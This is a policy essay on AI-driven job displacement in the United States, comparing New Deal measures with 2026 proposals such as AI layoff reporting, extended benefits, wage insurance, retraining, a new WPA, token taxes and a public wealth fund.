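Manning and Aguirre score occupations on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. The score averages four things: how much savings workers could use quickly, how similar their skills are to the skills other jobs need, how dense their local job market is, and how few of them are 55 or older. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median. Another 6.1 million, most of them clerical workers, are in occupations that score in the bottom quarter.

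| Occupation | AI exposure (percent) | Capacity to adapt (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68 | 100 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |
| Legal secretaries | 75 | 37 | 155,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82 | 29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries outside law, medicine and executive offices | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |

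Accountants, computer programmers and financial advisers score only moderately for occupations this exposed. They have plenty of savings, but their skills are more specialised or more of them are near retirement.

The scores are averages, so they don't show which programmers have large debts and no savings. They also rank workers against each other, so half of the workforce will always be above the median, however hard it becomes to find a job. Savings may also help less than the score implies. They let people search for longer without falling behind on bills, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence in earlier research that this leads to better-paid work.

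### Which jobs could absorb them?

Care work is the most obvious option. More than half of the new jobs in the areas hit by Chinese imports were in health and education, and hands-on care is less exposed to AI than office work. But many care jobs pay far less than professional ones, and the better-paid ones, such as nursing, require a licence and years of training. Pay could also fall if many people moved into care at once. Manning and Aguirre give the example of displaced clerks moving into child care, which could make jobs there less secure even though AI can do little of the work.

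Electricians and some other skilled tradespeople have low AI exposure and a high capacity to adapt, but that describes people who already do the work. A 50-year-old lawyer would need several years to join them.

Building data centres has created jobs quickly. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, according to the Fortune article that counts AI layoffs. That is less than one job for every 100 people in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Many of these jobs will end when the buildings are finished or when the borrowing that funds construction stops.

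New work around AI is the hardest to predict. People might check its output, adapt it to a particular business or take legal responsibility for what it produces. Early evidence on training for such work is not very encouraging. Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025) found that exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less in earnings than those who chose more general training. Participants had fairly low incomes, so professionals might do better. New jobs may also appear in unexpected places, as secretarial jobs did in industries that had never had them.

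### If AI can do the next job too

Tractors could do farm work but not build ships, so people who left farms could take jobs in wartime shipyards. AI may not leave professionals a similar alternative, because a system that can do an accountant's work can probably do much of a financial analyst's or an insurance underwriter's. This is the most serious difference from the 1930s, when the main obstacle was a shortage of jobs, which ended when demand recovered. More demand would not help people if AI could do every job open to them more cheaply.

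It also weakens the hopeful part of Manning and Aguirre's results. They treat workers as adaptable if many other jobs use similar skills, and they give more weight to occupations the government expects to grow by 2034. But the more closely another office job resembles the one a person lost, the more likely AI can do it too. They acknowledge that their scores may not hold if AI makes whole skills redundant. In that case, professionals would have to leave office work altogether, and the Pennsylvania figures suggest that changing sector costs far more than changing employer.

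How soon this might happen is very uncertain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but changed position largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil is more cautious, giving a median date of 2040 for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published in November. Erdil also saw about a 20 percent chance that AI would start improving so rapidly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029.

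These forecasts differ less than their dates suggest because they describe different things. AI could match the best tax lawyer years before it could do every job, including manual work. Firms may also take a long time to use what AI can do. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross explain why AT&T took nearly a century to automate its telephone operators' work. Call switching was connected to almost everything else the company did, so AT&T first had to adapt the business and the technology to each other. Firms have adopted generative AI much faster, but using it is easier than reorganising a business around it.

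Suppose a 40-year-old accountant loses her job in 2027 and spends four years qualifying as an electrician. She would start work in 2031. Patel expects AI to match the best accountants before then, so leaving the profession would look wise. By Erdil's median date for full automation, she would be 53, with about nine years in the new trade. That might be long enough to repay the cost of training, but not to last until retirement. If she had retrained as a financial analyst instead, her new job might already be as exposed as her old one by the time she qualified.

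## What does the record say about policies proposed for AI job losses?

The New Deal's results support helping displaced people directly more than helping them through owners or employers. American lawmakers have so far done little of either for people who lose jobs to AI. Three states have rules on reporting layoffs caused by AI, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main bills on benefits, retraining, public jobs or AI taxes. Many of these proposals resemble something the government tried in the 1930s.

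| Proposal | Nearest New Deal measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting AI layoffs | None | State rules in California, Connecticut and New York; federal bill pending |
| Longer unemployment benefits | Unemployment insurance (1935) | Draft Senate bill |
| Wage insurance | None | Economists' proposals |
| Retraining with income support | Loans and farm training for displaced families | Draft Senate bill; private pilots |
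| Public jobs | Work relief and public works | House bill and resolution |
| Pausing debts | Foreclosure moratoria | Used for student loans in the pandemic |
| Taxes on AI | The AAA's tax on crop processors | Several bills and drafts |
| Public wealth fund | None | Senate bill |

### Reporting AI layoffs

Large American employers already have to give notice of mass layoffs. On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 951, which requires those notices to disclose when AI or other automation was wholly or substantially the cause. Unions sponsored the law and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law takes effect in July 2027. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, a law firm's summary, explains that it leaves the 60-day notice period, the penalties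 and the size of layoff covered unchanged, so the notices still won't cover small layoffs. Nor will they cover vacancies that firms leave unfilled, which account for most of the decline so far in junior jobs exposed to AI.

New York added a similar question to its layoff notices in 2025. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no employer cited AI in the year that followed. Yet companies across the country publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Connecticut's law took effect in October, so it is too early to judge.

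A federal bill would go further. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in November 2025. According to the Office of Sen. Warner (2025), major companies and federal agencies would report AI's effects on their jobs every quarter, and the Labor Department would publish the results. Representative Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version, expects the data to cover changes in hiring as well as layoffs, which would make it much more useful than the state notices.

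Nothing in the New Deal closely matches these laws. Congress did not set up a committee to investigate the decade's migration until 1940.

### Longer benefits, or larger ones?

Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935 but excluded farm labourers. Today's system also leaves people out, such as gig workers and graduates who have never had a job. In October 2026 Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released a draft bill to cover some of them. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes national minimum standards for benefits and a "jobseeker's allowance" for people whom regular insurance misses. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard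 of up to 26.

Longer unemployment benefits would do little for the laid-off analyst in the earlier mortgage example. The household's savings ran out after five months, before the ordinary six-month benefit ended, so extending the benefit to a year would not delay the first missed payment. If the analyst had a partner who took home $2,500, the extension would delay that missed payment from month 10 to month 13.

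For about four months in 2020, the federal government added $600 a week, or $2,600 a month, to unemployment benefits. The same supplement would cut the analyst's monthly shortfall from $4,000 to $1,400, and the analyst's savings could last 14 months if the regular benefit and the supplement both continued. Paying the supplement to a million people for 26 weeks would cost $15.6 billion. In 2020, the flat amount gave many low-paid workers more than they had earned at work, which critics said would discourage them from going back.

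The Office of Sen. Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) calls the pandemic programmes "vital" for keeping people housed and fed, but says they fixed none of the unemployment insurance system's underlying problems. The Act's sponsors were promoting a permanent replacement, so the summary is not a neutral evaluation. Congress did, however, get money to unemployed people without waiting years for a new system.

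Today's safety net also weakens the comparison with the 1930s. A laid-off accountant has unemployment insurance, insured bank deposits and a claim to a federal pension, none of which an Oklahoma tenant had in 1933. Large numbers of displaced professionals are therefore unlikely to end up in tents, as some farm migrants in California did. But Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance is meant to cover temporary losses of income, not to carry people through structural economic change. Displaced workers can earn less for many years after their benefits end.

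Losing a job can now also mean losing health insurance, which few Americans had in 1933. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to a long-term unemployment programme. People who keep their employer's plan after a layoff generally have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own, so premiums could use up a benefit that otherwise looks adequate.

### Topping up a lower wage

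Wage insurance pays people part of the difference between their old wage and a lower one in a new job. Because it starts when someone accepts work, which is when unemployment benefits stop, in theory it encourages people to go back sooner. The economist Litan (2016) argued in *Wage insurance* that it could appeal to both political parties, and in 2026 published a costed plan for "transition insurance" for workers displaced by AI.

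The New Deal had no wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay workers lose when they move to a lower-paid job. It might have helped the managers and shopkeepers who left the Dust Bowl for less skilled work. Congress later tried it on a small scale for workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to imports. Under terms set in 2015, the government paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years, if the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

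Those limits suited factory workers better than professionals. Suppose the analyst who earned $130,000 finds a job at $65,000 after three months. The new salary is too high to qualify. Even without that rule, $10,000 over two years comes to about $417 a month, which would delay the first missed mortgage payment only from month 9 to month 10. Replacing half of the lost salary would provide $32,500 a year, enough to close the household's monthly shortfall. But that would cost $65,000 over two years, and taxpayers who earn $50,000 might reasonably ask why they should pay someone who earns more than they do.

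Paying a million people the old maximum of $10,000 each would cost $10 billion. A programme of that size could considerably help clerks, who have smaller savings and would lose fewer dollars by changing jobs.

### Retraining, and who has to prove what

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which began in 1962, offered retraining and longer benefits to workers hurt by imports. Workers first had to petition the government, which investigated whether imports had caused their job losses. The Economic Security Project cites Jacob Leibenluft's work on how past trade adjustment failed to help displaced workers. The lessons from that work are that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and leave workers free to choose what to do next.

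AI programmes could run into the same problem of proof. Wyden's draft would create "Transition Wages" for people displaced by technological change who are learning new skills. Deciding who qualifies would require evidence that technology caused the job loss, and New York's experience suggests that employers will not volunteer it. A graduate who had never been hired could not point to a layoff. Opening the programme to everyone who loses a long-held job would avoid these disputes but cost more.

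Blake reports that this support could add up to 26 weeks of income, but also quotes a Roll Call account that puts the limit at two years. Under either limit, the support would end well before a displaced accountant finished four years of training as an electrician. The draft also includes a pilot programme for tuition.

The best results come from courses that train people for specific jobs employers are already trying to fill. Evaluations of two such programmes, WorkAdvance and Project QUEST, found earnings gains of 11 to 40 percent, according to Quartz. Project QUEST trained people for health care jobs, and participants were still earning over $5,000 a year more nine years after enrolling. That is a large gain for someone on a low wage but would replace only a small part of what the analyst lost. Colleges would also have fewer openings to train people for if AI reduced hiring across office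 work, and a local course that works for 500 nurses might not work if expanded to 500,000.

Other plans pay employers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, for a tax credit covering 30 percent of the cost of AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The credit would help employees learn to use AI, which may prevent some layoffs, but it offers nothing to people already out of work.

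Private money is also going into training. RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million, four partner states and corporate partners including Anthropic, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). $500 million is about $82 for each of the 6.1 million highly exposed Americans whom Manning and Aguirre consider least able to adapt. The money could pay for useful trials but not for retraining on a national scale.

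In the 1930s, the nearest equivalent was the government's loans to destitute farm families, whose results nobody has convincingly measured.

### Could a new WPA employ professionals?

The Works Progress Administration (WPA) was the New Deal's main work-relief agency after 1935. The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026, would create an agency with the same initials, the Work Protection Administration. It would give grants to local governments, nonprofits, unions and schools to create jobs, according to Casar's office. Representative Ayanna Pressley has separately reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee at $25 an hour or more, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026).

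At $25 an hour, a full-time job costs $52,000 a year in wages. Matching even the smaller workforces of the late 1930s, about 1.5 million people, would cost $78 billion a year before materials and supervision.

The New Deal evidence supports these plans as a way to keep money flowing into a local economy, but it gives less reason to expect lasting private jobs, particularly from relief. A legal job guarantee would remove one reason people stayed on relief work, because anyone who lost a private job could return. But it would compete with every private job that pays under $25 an hour, so it could cause more crowding out than economists found in cities after 1935.

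Few professionals would want relief work on a building site, and a 58-year-old translator might not be able to do it. Casar's bill partly avoids this problem by including education, health care and scientific research, and the WPA also hired teachers and writers. Pay is a bigger obstacle for high earners. The $52,000 would be 40 percent of the analyst's old salary, while an office clerk might lose little or nothing. A guarantee would probably attract clerks first, and well-paid professionals only after they had used up their savings.

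Public employment could also be voluntary and smaller. Edwards suggests letting unemployed people choose a public job instead of benefits, starting with an expanded AmeriCorps, the federal service programme. Anthropic's Claude Corps would place 1,000 people trained in AI at nonprofits such as food banks and legal aid offices. Shelton (2026), in *Former Obama official on AI anxiety and the depression nobody remembers*, welcomes the plan and names the WPA among the national efforts that should inspire funders. Work relief in the winter of 1933–34 employed up to 4,000 times as many people as Claude Corps would.

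### Pausing debts

A pause on debt payments is the modern version of a foreclosure moratorium. As their sponsors describe them, neither Wyden's package nor Casar's bill includes one. The largest recent pause, on federal student loans, began in March 2020 and lasted more than three years. The state moratoria of the 1930s made private lenders wait for their money, but the government owned most of the student loans and could stop collecting without doing so.

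How much a pause helps depends on which debt it covers. Pausing the analyst's student loan payments would save too little to delay the first missed mortgage payment, but pausing the $2,800 mortgage payment would make the savings last through month 10. By then, though, the household would owe $28,000 in postponed payments and still have no salary. Iowa's courts gave more time to farmers who had some prospect of paying. An analyst with a job offer would meet that standard, but a translator in a shrinking profession might not.

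### Taxing AI

Casar's bill would pay for its jobs programme with a tax on AI companies. They would owe 2 percent of the value of the tokens their models process (the small units of text by which firms measure and charge for AI use) or 3 percent of revenue from AI services, whichever was more. These rates would apply while unemployment was 5 percent or less, and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. For models that anyone can download, the tax would fall on firms that use them to reduce workforce costs.

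At the starting rate, every $100 billion of AI revenue would raise at least $3 billion, enough to pay about 58,000 people $25 an hour. Paying 1.5 million people the same wage would require taxing $2.6 trillion of revenue at that rate, so either the rate would have to rise substantially or most of the money would have to come from elsewhere.

Casar argued in The American Prospect that the tax would also slow job losses. That seems unlikely at these rates. If $5,000 worth of tokens does work that used to cost $50,000 in salary, a 2 percent tax adds $100 to the price. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, has said the company would accept a 10 percent tax, which would add $500. To make the salary competitive, the tax would have to be many times the price of the tokens.

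Other proposals would tax data centres. In an August 2026 white paper, Democrats on the Senate Finance Committee propose an excise tax on data centres to help affected workers and communities. They expect the biggest technology firms to pay most of it. Representative Andrea Salinas would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use. She estimates that this would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies annual use of 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The money could go to housing, public lands and infrastructure, and would not be reserved for displaced workers.

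Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* collects the main objections to AI taxes. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution think a tax aimed only at AI would slow its adoption and do "far less than its supporters hope". They would rather change how the government taxes capital in general, since income from owning things already faces lower taxes than income from work. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy also favours broader taxes on capital gains. The Tax Foundation and the Cato Institute warn that measures against American data centres would send construction overseas, although Cato's Scott Lincicome would also end the industry's subsidies.

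The New Deal tax most like an AI tax was the one on crop processors, which paid for the AAA until the Supreme Court struck down the programme. The programme's benefits depended on that tax. Benefits funded by an AI tax would be similarly vulnerable even if the courts upheld the tax, because a price war could cut AI companies' revenue just when cheap AI was displacing the most people.

### A share for everyone

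Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own part of the AI industry. His American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual receipts of at least $200 million. The fund would distribute 5 percent of its value each year, according to the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which would make the annual distribution $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American.

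Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress but noted that some in the AI industry support sharing AI profits with the public. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported that OpenAI proposed its own Public Wealth Fund in an April 2026 paper that also called for fast-response safety-net programmes. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked whether it supported the tax and public-ownership bills in Congress.

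Unlike unemployment benefits, a fund's dividends would rise if AI companies prospered, which may be when AI displaces the most people, and nobody would have to prove why their job had disappeared. But $1,000 a year is under 2 percent of what the analyst lost. An equal dividend compensates the public for AI's general effects but does little for the minority who lose their careers.

Giving $1,000 a month to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, nine times as much as the Sanders dividend. Guaranteed-income experiments, which give a limited number of people regular cash for a few years, can show whether recipients work less or pay their bills more reliably, but not how prices and wages would respond if everybody received the money, or what people would do if there were few jobs to return to. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the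 AI Age* rejects universal basic income as the goal and argues instead for economic dignity for workers and families.

The New Deal offers no precedent for either idea. Its regular payments went to particular groups, such as farmers who took land out of production or older people who had worked in jobs covered by Social Security.

### When the money goes to owners

The AAA's subsidies in the cotton states show the risk of letting owners control the money. Owners were not allowed to displace their tenants, but tenants had little means of enforcing the ban.

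Firms can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, and bills from Wyden and Warner would end this for data centres. Firms also deduct wages immediately, but they owe payroll tax of 7.65 percent on most of those wages, so a million dollars of salaries can cost $76,500 more than a million dollars of computers. Bill Gates has complained that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

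The parallel with the AAA is limited. A cotton landlord got more money specifically by removing a family, whereas a data centre's owner gets the deduction whether or not anyone loses a job, and usually does not employ the accountants whose work its computers take over. The 1930s evidence of displacement also comes from the Cotton South, not the wheat country.

The danger is greater when the government pays an employer to keep or retrain staff, because the employer then controls both the money and the job. A firm could collect a training credit and dismiss those workers a year later unless the law made it repay the money. Workers would need a claim they could enforce themselves, such as a right to severance pay or to a share of the subsidy. California's SB 947 requires a person to review an automated decision to dismiss a worker. This protects against careless decisions but gives the worker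 no right to the job.

In *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026), the political scientist Hertel-Fernandez proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. This would give workers the role in administration that cotton tenants lacked. Unions would have to build much of this system from scratch, since Hertel-Fernandez also says their membership is at a historic low.

### Should policy help people stay in their profession?

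The foreclosure moratoria left farmers' children slightly more likely to be farming in 1950, when factories offered better prospects. A subsidy that keeps people in accounting would carry the same risk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has suggested trials of a four-day week at full pay. A shorter week might also keep more people in a shrinking profession by spreading the remaining work among them.

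Whether such a subsidy harms workers depends on what else they could do. Suppose it lets a 55-year-old accountant keep earning $60,000 a year for ten years, a total of $600,000. Retraining would mean two years without pay, then eight years at $80,000 with a good job or $40,000 without one, for a total of $640,000 or $320,000. Retraining therefore pays more on average only if the chance of finding the good job is above 88 percent. Support of $30,000 a year during training would lower that threshold to 69 percent.

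A 25-year-old with 40 years left to work needs only a 58 percent chance of finding a good job elsewhere for leaving accounting to be worthwhile, even without support and with a subsidy that lasts all 40 years. These sums ignore interest and the possibility of returning to accounting, but they show why protection is more likely to harm the young. If AI could do the alternative jobs too, the chance of finding a good one would be low at any age, and people would lose much less by staying in accounting. Either way, temporary help for older workers and generous training support for younger ones would be sensible.

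### Acting now or waiting for evidence

Some groups want Congress to act before the damage is clear. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from Equitable Growth, a research group that favours a stronger safety net, argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers today. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also calls for planning now, beginning with training. Most Americans support the general goal. In an October AP-NORC poll that Blake cites, nearly 80 percent said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important.

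Other proposals start with measurement. Representative Valerie Foushee's AI Workforce Impact Study Act would have Congress's auditors count the jobs that AI creates, eliminates or changes. Supporters quoted by the Office of Rep. Foushee (2026) want later decisions to rest on facts rather than speculation. Foushee and Jacobs also introduced the token tax with Casar, so they evidently think Congress can act before the count is finished. In *Workforce policy for the age of AI*, Brookings recommends targeted, adaptable policies because it expects AI's effects to be uneven.

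Congress could also pass a law now that spends little until conditions worsen. Casar's tax rate would rise once unemployment passed 5 percent. Senator Brian Schatz has proposed an automatic government response if unemployment exceeds 5.5 percent for two consecutive quarters, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*. Wyden's 52 weeks of benefits would require unemployment of 8.5 percent. In November 2026 unemployment was 4.0 percent, well below all three thresholds.

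Automatic triggers for aid avoid the delay of passing a law in a crisis. But the unemployment rate is a poor way to detect displacement by AI, and it would also trigger aid in an ordinary recession. Employment among experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI would be a better trigger, but the best current data on it come from a private payroll company. Before Congress could tie billions of dollars to such a measure, the government would have to collect the data itself and define the measure so that employers could not easily manipulate it.
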